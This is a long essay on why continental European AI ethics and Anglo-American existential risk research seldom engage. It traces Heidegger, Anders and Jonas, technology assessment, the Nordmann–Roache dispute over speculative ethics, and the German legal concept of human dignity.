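# Why continental European AI ethics and Anglo-American existential risk research rarely engage

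## The two traditions and what it would mean for them to engage

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, a long letter on artificial intelligence (AI) that never mentions superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in practically all cognitive tasks. That same week Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who studies the risk of human extinction, welcomed much of the letter in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* but called the omission of superintelligence its worst flaw.

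The letter and the reply come from two groups of scholars who both warn about AI but seldom read each other's work. Continental European AI ethics, the continental tradition for short, is centred in the universities, churches and ethics councils of the German-speaking countries and their neighbours. It draws on Kant, phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience), critical theory (the Frankfurt School's analysis of modern society), theology, and the study of how technology affects society. Existential risk research grew up around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. It studies the chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and AI is now one of the main dangers it examines.

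### People, institutions and basic terms

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher in Karlsruhe, holds two of the continental tradition's central posts. He directs the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis and heads the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which the institute runs. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher in Munich, sat on the German Ethics Council when it wrote its 2023 opinion on humans and machines. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and phenomenologist in Heidelberg, defends an embodied view of the person against the idea that the mind is a program. Paolo Benanti, a theologian, advises the Vatican on AI. The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch does more campaigning than teaching, but argues from similar premises about rights and dignity.

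Technology assessment is the practice of studying a technology's social consequences before and during its introduction, often for a parliament. According to its *About us* page, TAB has worked for the Bundestag since 1990, and its tasks include horizon scanning, the search for technologies still at an early stage. People in this tradition therefore look ahead too, so an interest in the future does not distinguish existential risk research from it.

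Human dignity is the worth each person has as an end in themselves. Dignity in Kant's sense has no price that something else could match, so no amount of benefit elsewhere makes up for violating it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch's Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp conclude that moral worth of this kind does not add up to a total large enough to outweigh duties to people now alive.

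The central figure in existential risk research is Nick Bostrom, who introduced its main concept and directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. The astronomer Martin Rees helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hecker's Cambridge thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), surveyed the field from the perspective of political theory and described it as "largely limited" to Britain and the United States.

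Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal). Genocide is terminal but local, for example, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, where "terminal" includes cases in which humanity survives but its prospects are permanently and severely damaged. On this definition, a pandemic that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation later recovered, while an unbreakable worldwide tyranny might count even if nobody died. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* specifies "premature" extinction because, as Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so the catastrophe is that humanity ends early.

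The same definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", a wider class than human beings. *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay on the website of Heidelberg University's centre for apocalyptic studies (CAPAS), objects that this class could include some future AI. The objection is serious for anyone who starts from the worth of each human being, because the definition places value in intelligence and its potential, and human beings matter under it as the present carriers of that intelligence.

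Effective altruism and longtermism supply much of the moral reasoning on this side. In *Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill (2017) defines effective altruism as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the result. Longtermism is the view that protecting the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, or, in a stronger version, *the* key priority. Müller and Spielkamp define longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, which is close to the strong version. They also attribute to effective altruism a preference for impartial calculation, which MacAskill's definition leaves open. Yet they accept that future people matter and that people today owe them a decent world. Some of what looks like a clash of principles is therefore a disagreement about which version of these views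 is meant, though much of the calculation Müller and Spielkamp dislike does happen in practice.

### Why the labels are rough

Where researchers come from or work doesn't reliably show which tradition they belong to. Bostrom and Häggström both belong to existential risk research, though both are Swedish and Häggström works in Gothenburg. Astrid Grelz, who is also in Sweden, at Lund, writes about Günther Anders, Karl Jaspers and Hans Jonas, three German-speaking philosophers of the atomic age, in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (2026). Across the Atlantic, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods draw on Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Adorno to criticise Bostrom in *Calamity Theory* (2021).

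"Continental" is also misleading because philosophers often use it as the opposite of "analytic", the style of explicit, piecemeal argument that dominates English-speaking departments, and many German philosophers are analytic. Nida-Rümelin, for example, trained in the analytic philosophy of science and wrote on decision theory before turning to digital technology. Technology assessment also began in Washington, although it now seems European. Grunwald credits its parliamentary form to politicians in the US Congress, including Edward Kennedy. Congress set up an office for technology assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. TAB writes in an account of its own origins that Germans often took this office as a model.

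A scholar's tradition, then, depends on where their argument begins and which books it relies on. American research on algorithmic bias and fairness therefore belongs to neither. Researchers in this field usually begin with a group of people whom a system treats worse than others, for example in lending or face recognition, and ask how to measure the gap, who is responsible for it and how to close it. Their work involves neither extinction nor a theory of how technology affects human self-understanding.

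### The other divide

That American research is one side of a better-known dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, conducted mostly in English and mostly within computer science. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two camps that rarely write together, with 83.1 per cent of the co-authorship links in its data falling within a camp. The paper traces AI safety, the technical and policy research on keeping advanced systems from causing severe harm, to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Safety researchers tend to attribute failures to badly specified objectives. AI ethics researchers study systems already in use and tend to attribute failures to institutions that carry existing injustices into new technology.

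The two divides overlap a good deal. Existential risk research on AI shares founders and many research problems with AI safety, although plenty of safety work, such as making image classifiers robust, doesn't assume anything about extinction. AI ethics and the continental tradition both focus first on present harms and corporate power, and Roytburg and Miller count critical theory among the roots of AI ethics. Häggström goes further and treats the Pope's denial that AI is really intelligent as essentially the position of the American AI ethicists Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru.

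An objection based on dignity can remain even after engineers do everything a fairness researcher asks for. If they removed all bias from a weapon that picks its own targets, they would resolve the fairness complaint, but the objection that a machine decides whom to kill would still apply.

The evidence differs too. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) to study how the ethics and safety camps treat each other. They took the ethics papers from two English-language conferences and the safety papers largely from research laboratories and individual researchers. Neither set could have included a German monograph, an ethics council's opinion or a papal letter, so their figures concern a related divide and can't simply be applied to this one.

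### Four grades of engagement

Whether two groups "engage" depends on how strictly we define the word. We can distinguish four degrees of engagement: citing the other group's work, answering its arguments, writing with its members, and changing one's view in response.

A text cites the other tradition if it names a work from it, however it uses that work. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites both Anders and the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines build ever more intelligent machines. It also lists the fear that an armed, autonomous AI could wipe out humanity among the overestimated risks, and blames such misjudgements on unclear concepts, social media and conspiracy myths. This claim about why people hold the belief gives no reason to think the belief false. Interest in the other direction has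 grown recently. Benjamin Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, reports that philosophers concerned with extinction and existential risk are rediscovering Anders.

Answering an argument requires more, because the writer has to restate the other side's reasoning in a way its holders would recognise and then give a reason for or against one of its steps. Häggström does this in his reply to the Pope. He quotes the letter's description of machine learning as a form of statistical adaptation and objects that brains, too, consist of simple parts. He then concedes that someone who believes in an immortal soul can consistently reject the comparison. On the continental side, Philip Højme's *Whose Survival?* (2019) uses the tools of Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, the founders of critical theory, to challenge Bostrom's notion of existential risk.

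How common such answers are depends on who is counting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that develop a rigorous and systematic case against the existential risk position, and named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. Højme's article and *Calamity Theory* were both in print by then, though the two traditions would probably disagree about whether they count as rigorous and systematic.

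Writing together means that members of both traditions sign a text with a common line of argument. This includes a joint paper that sets out exactly where its authors disagree, but not an edited volume in which each side contributes its own chapter. Surnames can be a misleading guide to which tradition someone belongs to. Vincent Müller, a German philosopher, surveyed AI experts with Bostrom, but both work in the analytic manner, so their survey doesn't count as the two traditions writing together.

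Changing one's view means giving up or revising a claim, method or priority because of an argument from the other tradition. This is the hardest grade to observe, because people often change their minds without saying who persuaded them, and some may do so without ever having cited the other side. Each of the four grades requires more of a scholar than the one before, but scholars don't have to go through them in order.

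Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh score each paper's engagement with the other field from 1 to 4. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if it really engages with the other field's positions, and 4 if those positions are its central topic. Of these grades of engagement, citing corresponds to a 2 and answering an argument to a 3 or 4, depending mainly on how much of the paper the answer takes up. The scale doesn't cover writing together or changing one's view, because it scores only the content of single texts. Their experience also suggests that engagement is hard to score precisely. When they first checked a language model's scores by hand, agreement on engagement reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.68 only after they had gone back over the disputed cases.

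### Two families of explanation

The two traditions study similar enough subjects that their lack of engagement needs explaining. Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Anders were writing about technology and the fate of humanity in the decades after the Second World War. Yet Hecker quotes Rees as saying in 2017 that only "a small community of serious thinkers" had seriously addressed existential risks. Schuster and Woods point out that the old rift between analytic and continental philosophy does not excuse this neglect, because existential risk research presents itself as interdisciplinary.

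Some explanations are social. Funders pay for one kind of work and ignore another, and appointment committees reward the same kind. Conferences and journals gather people who already know each other. A book in German may go unread in Oxford. If causes like these explain most of the separation, researchers in the two traditions might have much to say to each other but lack the occasion.

The other kind of explanation is that the traditions disagree about substance. They may differ over whether a machine can be the kind of thing that threatens humanity, whether lives and futures may be added up, and whether talk of extinction pushes aside rights and present harms. But disagreement usually produces argument, so it can explain silence only if at least one side also thinks that the other's question is confused or that the other's method has fixed the answer in advance.

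Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermists multiply even a small probability of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future people, so no present harm can weigh as much. They say genuine dialogue is "impossible" while this framework dominates. In the same paper, they complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources and powerful backing. They thus offer both an intellectual explanation and an institutional one. The two can reinforce each other, since funders pay for work that fits their beliefs and students learn to find convincing what their departments teach. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, discussing a related dispute, similarly distinguish bridging communities from bridging worldviews, and leave both tasks to sociologists and anthropologists.

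If the causes are mainly social, a scholar who gets past the social barriers and reads both literatures should find much in each that the other can use, whereas mainly substantive causes should lead that scholar to conclude that the two cannot be joined. Hecker, who read the German texts in the original and wrote in Cambridge partly on German public money, got a mixed result. Hecker reached an impasse with Heidegger, for whom the wish to secure the survival of the species is one more expression of the technological will to mastery. Arendt and Anders kept much of Heidegger's critique but still cared whether humanity survives, and Hecker places them on a middle ground between Heidegger and existential risk research.

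The Pope's omission is also hard to explain by doctrine alone. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) notes that an earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova*, discussed both human-level general AI and catastrophic risk in January 2025, sixteen months before the letter that left them out.

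## The critique of technology, from Heidegger, Anders and Jonas to technology assessment

The impasse that Hecker reached with Heidegger goes back to a lecture on technology that Heidegger gave in Munich in 1953 and published the following year. Heidegger asked what sets modern technology apart from older crafts, and his answer concerns how people in a technological age come to see the world, much more than it concerns machines. He thought this way of seeing was a danger that would remain even if every device worked perfectly and hurt nobody.

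### Heidegger's enframing

The lecture starts from the widely accepted definition of technology as a means to an end and the human activity of making and using such means. Heidegger accepts this definition as correct but thinks it leaves out what matters. Whoever makes something brings into view a thing that was not there before. A silversmith who makes a chalice, for example, brings silver, a shape and a purpose together in an object that others can see and use. Technology is therefore also a way in which the world becomes apparent to people, which Heidegger calls "revealing".

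Heidegger argues that modern technology reveals things by making demands on them. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas a mining company treats a valley as a coal deposit. His best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joins the banks without demanding anything of the river, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure. Even as part of the landscape, he says, the Rhine is now a sight that the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups.

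Heidegger calls things that appear in this way "standing reserve", or stock. They count because they are available for the next use. People become stock too. He points to talk of human resources and of a clinic's supply of patients. He also describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the timber industry, which supplies the paper mills, which supply the newspapers. Heidegger uses "enframing" (*Gestell*) for whatever drives people to treat everything, themselves included, as stock to be ordered. Nobody decided on enframing, so people can't simply switch it off. The worst outcome for Heidegger is that people become stock while believing they are masters of the earth, and forget that they could ever see things differently.

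If Heidegger is right, fixing a device can't remove the danger. Suppose engineers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The system would manage forests, hospitals and workers exactly as its owners asked, and its owners would have even less occasion to wonder whether management was the right way to deal with them. Hecker finds the same attitude in existential risk research, which treats the future as a technological optimisation problem and measures possible futures against what technology could achieve.

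But a diagnosis that covers every modern practice gives no way to distinguish the better ones from the worse. In an earlier version of the lecture, given in Bremen in 1949, Heidegger called mechanised agriculture "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933. Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, two of his Jewish students, fled Germany that year. Both kept his suspicion that technology is more than a set of tools, but they also wanted to say which uses of it were monstrous and what people ought to do.

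### Anders and the bomb

In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), Anders argues that people can now make far more than they can imagine, and can imagine more than they can feel or answer for. He calls this distance the "Promethean gap". A person can picture and mourn one death, and can perhaps picture ten, but cannot picture the hundred thousand deaths that a bomber crew can cause in a moment. Anders calls us "inverted utopians" because utopians cannot make the world they imagine, while we cannot imagine the world we are making.

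The gap helps explain how ordinary people take part in mass killing without hatred or even much feeling. Anders's example was Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had flown ahead to check the weather over Hiroshima and who later committed petty crimes and spent time in psychiatric hospitals. Anders, who began writing to him in 1959, thought Eatherly's breakdown was a sane response to having helped with something too large to grasp, and that the calm of the others involved needed more explanation.

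He also denied that the atomic bomb is a weapon in the usual sense. A means should serve an end, but a large enough nuclear war would destroy every end anyone could have in fighting it. People used to say that all human beings are mortal, but now they have to say that humanity as a whole can be killed. Disarmament would not fully restore the earlier condition, since the knowledge of how to build the bomb would survive. Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) sums up the thought by saying that technology used to develop within history, but history has developed within technology since the bomb.

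Anders was thus writing about human extinction 46 years before Bostrom's *Existential Risks*. Both sides also noticed that people's feelings do not keep up with numbers. Yudkowsky calls this scope neglect and cites a survey in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000. The survey supports Anders's claim but counts somewhat against his explanation, because people can be numb to large numbers without modern technology. They probably were long before the bomb made this numbness deadly.

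Yudkowsky and Anders differ more in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Yudkowsky recommends trusting the multiplication where feeling fails. Anders wanted people to stretch their imagination and capacity to feel through deliberate exercise, until they could take in what they were doing. He would have seen someone who calculated correctly and felt nothing as another example of the gap.

### Jonas and the changed reach of action

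Jonas came to ethics late. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) traces his path from Heidegger's first seminars through a study of ancient Gnosticism, then a philosophy of living organisms, to *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*.

The book opens by arguing that modern technology has made the assumptions of earlier moral philosophy false. Earlier philosophers could assume that an act affected people nearby and fairly soon, and that anyone of good will knew enough to act well. Felling a wood or building a harbour raised few moral questions, because nature seemed able to recover from anything people did to it. The effects of technology now spread over the whole earth and over centuries, they add up, and many are irreversible. Genetics also brings changing human nature within reach.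 People's ability to predict has fallen behind their ability to act, so ignorance of the consequences becomes a moral problem in its own right.

Jonas thinks Kant's ethics cannot handle this situation. Kant asks whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle. But a person could, selfishly and without contradiction, will that the present generation live well and that humanity then come to an end. Jonas therefore proposes a new imperative, "Act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of ..." The word "genuine" means that bare survival is not enough. Survival would not satisfy the imperative if engineers had bred the capacity for responsibility out of the species. Jonas addressed the imperative mainly to governments, since private conduct seldom has effects on that scale.

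Jonas's argument for obeying this imperative begins with metabolism. An organism stays alive only by constantly replacing the matter it is made of, so even the simplest living thing has something at stake and, in that sense, a purpose. He holds that a world with purposes is better than one without, and that nature therefore already contains something good. Human beings, themselves a product of nature, can recognise this good and can protect or destroy it, and he argues that this power gives them a duty to protect it. His model is the newborn child, whose mere breathing places the adults around it under a duty to look after it.

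Guillaume doubts that the argument succeeds. In his view, Jonas reasons about values from the first step, so he does not slip by accident from facts to values, as critics of such arguments usually complain. The risk is that his reasoning is circular. Jonas also wanted to do without religion and never quite showed that reason alone would suffice. The argument will indeed do little to persuade someone who thinks a living world is no better than a dead one. This weakens the imperative less than it might seem to, because most people already believe that humanity should continue and need no metaphysics to believe it.

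Jonas recommends a "heuristics of fear" for decisions under uncertainty. He argues that people often learn what they value only when they see it threatened, so they should make themselves imagine the threat and, where forecasts differ, act on the catastrophic one. He adds that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle of environmental law, under which governments take provisional measures and revise them as the science improves. Jonas expected the uncertainty to stay and did not think that probability should settle the matter. Guillaume also finds it unclear how a democracy would put such an ethics into practice. The heuristic also gives people no way to choose between opposite policies when each could lead to an imaginable catastrophe. They may fear a technology, but they may also fear the disease or famine it could have prevented.

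### AI as a structure of power

Anders and Jonas write about what "we" can do and must answer for. Critical theorists of AI ask who this "we" is. Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher in Osnabrück, concludes a book with his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), in which he describes AI as a network of companies, data, machines, hard-to-see labour and the habits of millions of users. Many users enjoy the services and do themselves no obvious harm. The damage shows only in the aggregate, so Mühlhoff wants ethicists to practise "seeing structures". He compares people who miss such patterns to someone who denies the gender pay gap and sees only individual women, each earning a competitive wage.

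In his method, the ethicist first asks how the current picture of AI came to seem natural and whose interests it served, and only then judges which uses and laws to support. Ethicists who skip the first step end up with artificial puzzles such as the trolley problem, or they do unpaid work for the industry by removing bias from its products. In this ethics, people are responsible for more than they can control, because inventions outgrow the purposes their makers had in mind. Jonas would have agreed, though he said much less about capital and labour.

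Mühlhoff wants to use regulation to align companies with human values, and has no interest in aligning AI systems. He thinks the belief that an AI system can act on its own is wrong, but says that its effect on society matters more. He sees no point in calling the belief flawed, and would rather ask where it came from and who benefits from it.

These are good questions about any industry that profits from describing its products as almost alive, but answering them would not show whether a given system will do what its operators want. A company may gain from talk of dangerous AI even if its system really is dangerous. The kind of regulation Mühlhoff wants also assumes that companies can make their systems behave as the law requires. Whether they can is the technical problem he has set aside.

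### Technology assessment and its treatment of visions

Technology assessment turned concern with distant consequences into paid work. Its German name, *Technikfolgenabschätzung*, includes the word for consequences, *Folgen*. Grunwald's Karlsruhe institute runs an office for the Bundestag. Parliamentary committees propose topics, the office's staff commission expert studies, and the resulting report sets out options for legislators.

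The profession kept Jonas's demand that people look ahead before they act, but largely gave up trying to judge technology as a whole. In Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023), Grunwald asks for careful judgement of each AI application in its own setting, in place of utopian hopes or "fearing the demise of humans". He worries that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation more than human judgement, could gradually take away people's freedom without anyone having chosen that result. A follower of Heidegger might reply that such assessments are more of the same ordering, since they break technology down into effects that officials can manage. But a parliament needs a specific question to vote on, such as whether a welfare office may leave a decision to software, and the concept of enframing does not supply one.

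Assessors face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it but does not know what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on it for society to change it easily. Assessors who want to be early enough therefore have to work with claims about the future, many of which come from people with a commercial interest.

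Vision assessment, which Grunwald helped to develop, is a way of handling such claims. The assessor treats a vision as something that already influences budgets, laws and hopes, and first separates what scientists know, what the vision's authors assume and what they wish for. The assessor then judges how credible the vision is and whether it would solve a problem people actually have, and finally advises politicians and the public on how to deal with it.

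Nordmann gives an example from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40, about five letters, by the time of the workshop. At a similar rate of progress, the minutes continued, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. This forecast rests on only two measurements, which cannot show that growth will remain exponential. Nordmann adds that spelling by concentration may not even be a step towards transmitting thoughts, because a thought has a meaning and meanings may exist only between people.

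### The dispute over speculative ethics

Nordmann developed this criticism from a talk he gave in Oxford in March 2006, at a forum on life extension and human enhancement. He objected to arguments that begin with "if" and end with a demand. He grants that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. But in the debates he had in mind, people tend to shorten this to the claim that anyone who now doubts the research is an accomplice to murder. They drop the "if", though nobody has done anything to make the condition more likely. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

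He has three objections to ethics done in this way. It relies on credulity about the future, it uses up scarce moral attention that present problems need, and some of its questions make no sense. People can want to play the piano like Glenn Gould, but they have no standpoint from which to say what a better human species would be. It is unclear, for example, whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would get along. Those who speak of enhancing humanity therefore tend to picture a person as a technical system with separate settings, and propose to turn up one setting at a time.

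Two of Nordmann's examples come from Bostrom. In the first, Bostrom and Toby Ord argued that people who oppose raising human intelligence usually oppose lowering it too, and so seem to think the present level happens to be the best one. They suspected that these people simply prefer the status quo. Nordmann replies that this shifts the burden of proof onto people who decline to prepare for a future nobody can know. The second is a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that ruling out human-level AI by 2050 means making a big assumption that could well be false, and that the alternative therefore deserves consideration. Nordmann thinks Bostrom is inferring equal probability from uncertainty, and says the prospect "remains incredible". This reading is somewhat unfair, since Bostrom asked for consideration and did not put the chance at one half. But Bostrom's "could well" does imply a substantial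 probability, and the quoted passage offers no evidence for it.

Rebecca Roache, whom the Oxford blog Practical Ethics listed as a research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, answered Nordmann in 2008. *Speculative Ethics*, by King, Whitaker and Jones, sets out her argument. She argues that some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very beneficial, and that people ought to find out which are which so that they can avoid the first kind and pursue the second. This requires moral judgement, so ethicists ought to consider future possibilities. If they wait, she argues, scientists will develop technologies without moral guidance and leave ethicists to deal with the results.

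Roache also rejected the fallback position that ethicists may speculate as long as they leave out very unlikely scenarios. People send rescuers after a child lost in a cave even when the child is probably dead. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court over the remote possibility that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. Bacteria that resist every antibiotic would be a disaster worth preparing for before they exist.

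King and colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand find only part of this convincing. Knowing that some unlikely possibilities deserve attention is not enough to identify which ones do, and nobody can examine them all. The lawsuit shows that the plaintiffs took the black hole seriously, but not whether they were right to. Antibiotic resistance was already killing people when Roache wrote. Resistant staphylococci had worsened the influenza pandemic of 1957 and 1958, so an ethicist who considered only current problems would have come across the subject anyway.

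King and colleagues change the lost-child example to include several children in several caves and too few rescuers, and conclude that the team should go where the chances are best. Because the stakes are equal in every cave, this version shows only that probability should decide between equal losses. It doesn't address the interesting case for Roache and Bostrom, in which the less likely loss is far larger. King and colleagues allow speculation a legitimate place but give present and imminent problems some initial priority.

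The collider suggests a way to satisfy both Roache and Nordmann. Physicists at CERN examined the fear and pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth or the stars. They gave an improbable disaster the serious attention Roache wants and scrutinized the "if", as Nordmann asks, without taking up much of the world's moral attention.

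Nordmann returned to the subject with the Dutch scholar of technology Arie Rip in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). They cite Roache among those who want reflection to start as early as possible, and answer that such reflection takes attention away from other problems. Ethicists worried about implants that read thoughts, for example, while paying little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter mood and personality. Nordmann and Rip call for "reality checks" on predictions. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that speculation takes nothing away from other work, but it does not answer Roache's point about size, because a very large harm may deserve attention even when it is remote.

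So the two traditions did answer each other here, within three years and largely in one specialist journal, *NanoEthics*. The sides did not divide purely by nationality. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in the American magazine The New Atlantis, made a similar complaint, contrasting the new field with bioethics, whose subject matter had existed long before there were bioethicists. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, later accepted that extreme examples have some justification in basic moral theory, but warned that they can do harm in applied ethics. On the other side, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* uses the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Grunwald recognized that if Nordmann and Rip were right, large parts of nanoethics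 were misguided. He proposed treating its more remote parts as exploratory philosophy, which prepares questions but does not yet give advice.

Nordmann's position also fits awkwardly with his own tradition. He concludes that for a critique of present research "we do not even need to be particularly imaginative". Anders thought the failure of imagination was the central moral problem of the age, and Jonas made imagining distant harm a duty, so on this question both are closer to Roache than to Nordmann.

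### Nordmann's rule and earlier warnings

Some forecasts have turned out much as Nordmann would have expected. King and colleagues recall the fear that tiny self-replicating machines would turn the world into "grey goo", which distracted people from the toxicity of real nanomaterials. They also recall that in 1999 the geneticist Francis Collins described a hypothetical patient in 2010 whose genetic tests would determine which preventive drugs to take, but medicine in 2010 was nowhere near that. Yet the Human Genome Project had spent five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, and King and colleagues think this work led to useful guidelines and laws even though the timetable was wrong.

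Nordmann's rule would not have silenced the warnings about global warming, which proved sound. The trend was measurable, the physics was familiar, and nobody had to assume a scientific breakthrough. Nordmann himself uses global warming as his contrast, but in 2007 he added that "no one is calling for ethical consideration of life in a world-under-water". That remark no longer holds. Australia and Tuvalu had to think through the "then" for a treaty they signed in 2023, which gives Tuvaluans a way to move to Australia and affirms that their state will continue to exist despite rising seas.

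The atomic bomb is a harder case. Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spent the following years urging physicists to keep dangerous results secret, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. Other scientists discovered fission only at the end of 1938. By Nordmann's standard, Szilard was speculating for five years, until that discovery. Cloning shows that a reality check can also fail. King and colleagues list a 1984 paper, which concluded that mammals could not be cloned, among the confident scientific verdicts that later research overturned. An ethicist who had consulted the leading embryologists that year would have dropped the subject, twelve years before Dolly the sheep was born.

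It therefore depends on how strictly one takes the rule. If it only requires people to give evidence for the "if" before they insist on the "then", it would have let through most of the warnings that mattered, though some of them late. A stricter version that limits ethics to existing capabilities and problems would have shut out Szilard when secrecy might still have helped, and discouraged debate about cloning.

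Some of Nordmann's own examples have held up better than others. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with motor neurone disease had communicated through implanted electrodes at 62 words per minute, against roughly 160 in ordinary conversation. The workshop's forecast was too optimistic, but hardly absurd. Nordmann's distinction between controlling a device and reading a thought still holds, since the electrodes picked up her attempts to move her mouth. His verdict on human-level AI has held up less well. AI systems now hold conversations, write working software and produce mathematical proofs, and the burden of proof now falls on anyone who rules out human-level AI by 2050.

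He left room to change his mind. He wrote that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that the scenario underwrites research somebody is currently funding. The founders of DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general artificial intelligence, and investors funded them.

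## Human dignity as the starting point of German AI ethics

Technology assessors can tell a parliament how a new technology is likely to affect people, but they need a standard for deciding which effects are unacceptable. In Germany that standard is usually human dignity, an idea that philosophers and judges both use.

### Price, dignity and the object formula

Kant set out the idea in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that a thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. Skill and diligence have a market price, since an employer who loses one skilled and diligent worker can hire another. Wit and imagination have a "fancy price", because people enjoy them without needing them. A person has no equivalent and so has dignity. Kant based this dignity on autonomy, the ability to act on principles one has given oneself.

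Kant's practical rule is to treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means can be acceptable. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the trip and can refuse the next one. Kant's own example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he will break. The lender cannot have agreed to a false promise, so the borrower treats him merely as a means.

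After the Nazi dictatorship, the drafters of West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, drew on Christian thought as well as on Kant. Their first draft began by saying that the state exists for the human being and not the other way round. *La dignité de la personne humaine dans la jurisprudence de la Cour* (2014) recounts how this sentence disappeared and a paragraph by the law professor Hans Nawiasky moved up to first place, with a few cosmetic changes. Article 1 now begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and obliges every state authority to respect and protect it. Ireland had already mentioned dignity in its constitution in 1937 and Italy in 1947, although the same study calls Germany the first state to do so. Neither country gave it the same prominence or force. The legal scholar Thilo Rensmann points out that the Basic Law protects the pledge in Article 1 even against constitutional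 amendment, so no parliamentary majority can remove it.

Judges then needed a way to tell when the state had violated dignity. In the 1950s the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig adapted Kant's rule into the object formula. Under this formula, the state violates dignity when it reduces a particular person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. A judge only has to recognise treatment that denies dignity, without having to define dignity itself.

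*Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014) dates the Federal Constitutional Court's first use of the object formula to a ruling on telephone tapping of 15 December 1970. The court had already reasoned in much the same way in July 1969, in a case about a compulsory household survey with questions on holiday trips. It allowed the survey, but wrote that a state that forcibly catalogued someone's whole personality would be treating that person like a thing. German judges were therefore applying Kant's thought to data processing before most offices had a computer. In 1983 the court went further, ruling that dignity and personal freedom give people a right to decide what happens to their own data, and it struck down parts of a census law on that basis.

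### Why American and British ethicists lack this vocabulary

The US Constitution does not contain the word "dignity". American judges invoke it, but usually to interpret another right, such as the ban on cruel punishment. Britain has no codified constitution, and the main text of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, does not mention dignity. The object formula has been applied to Britain mainly by the European Court of Human Rights, which, as Bratiloveanu explains, took it from German law. In 1978, that court ruled against Britain because the authorities on the Isle of Man had birched a fifteen-year-old, treating him as an object in their power. The European Union later opened its Charter of Fundamental Rights with a close copy of the German wording.

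A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of committing further crimes. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, partly because it described a group and he was entitled to an individual sentence. A German lawyer would have recognised this complaint as a question of dignity. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, but required that future cases include a written warning about the program's limits.

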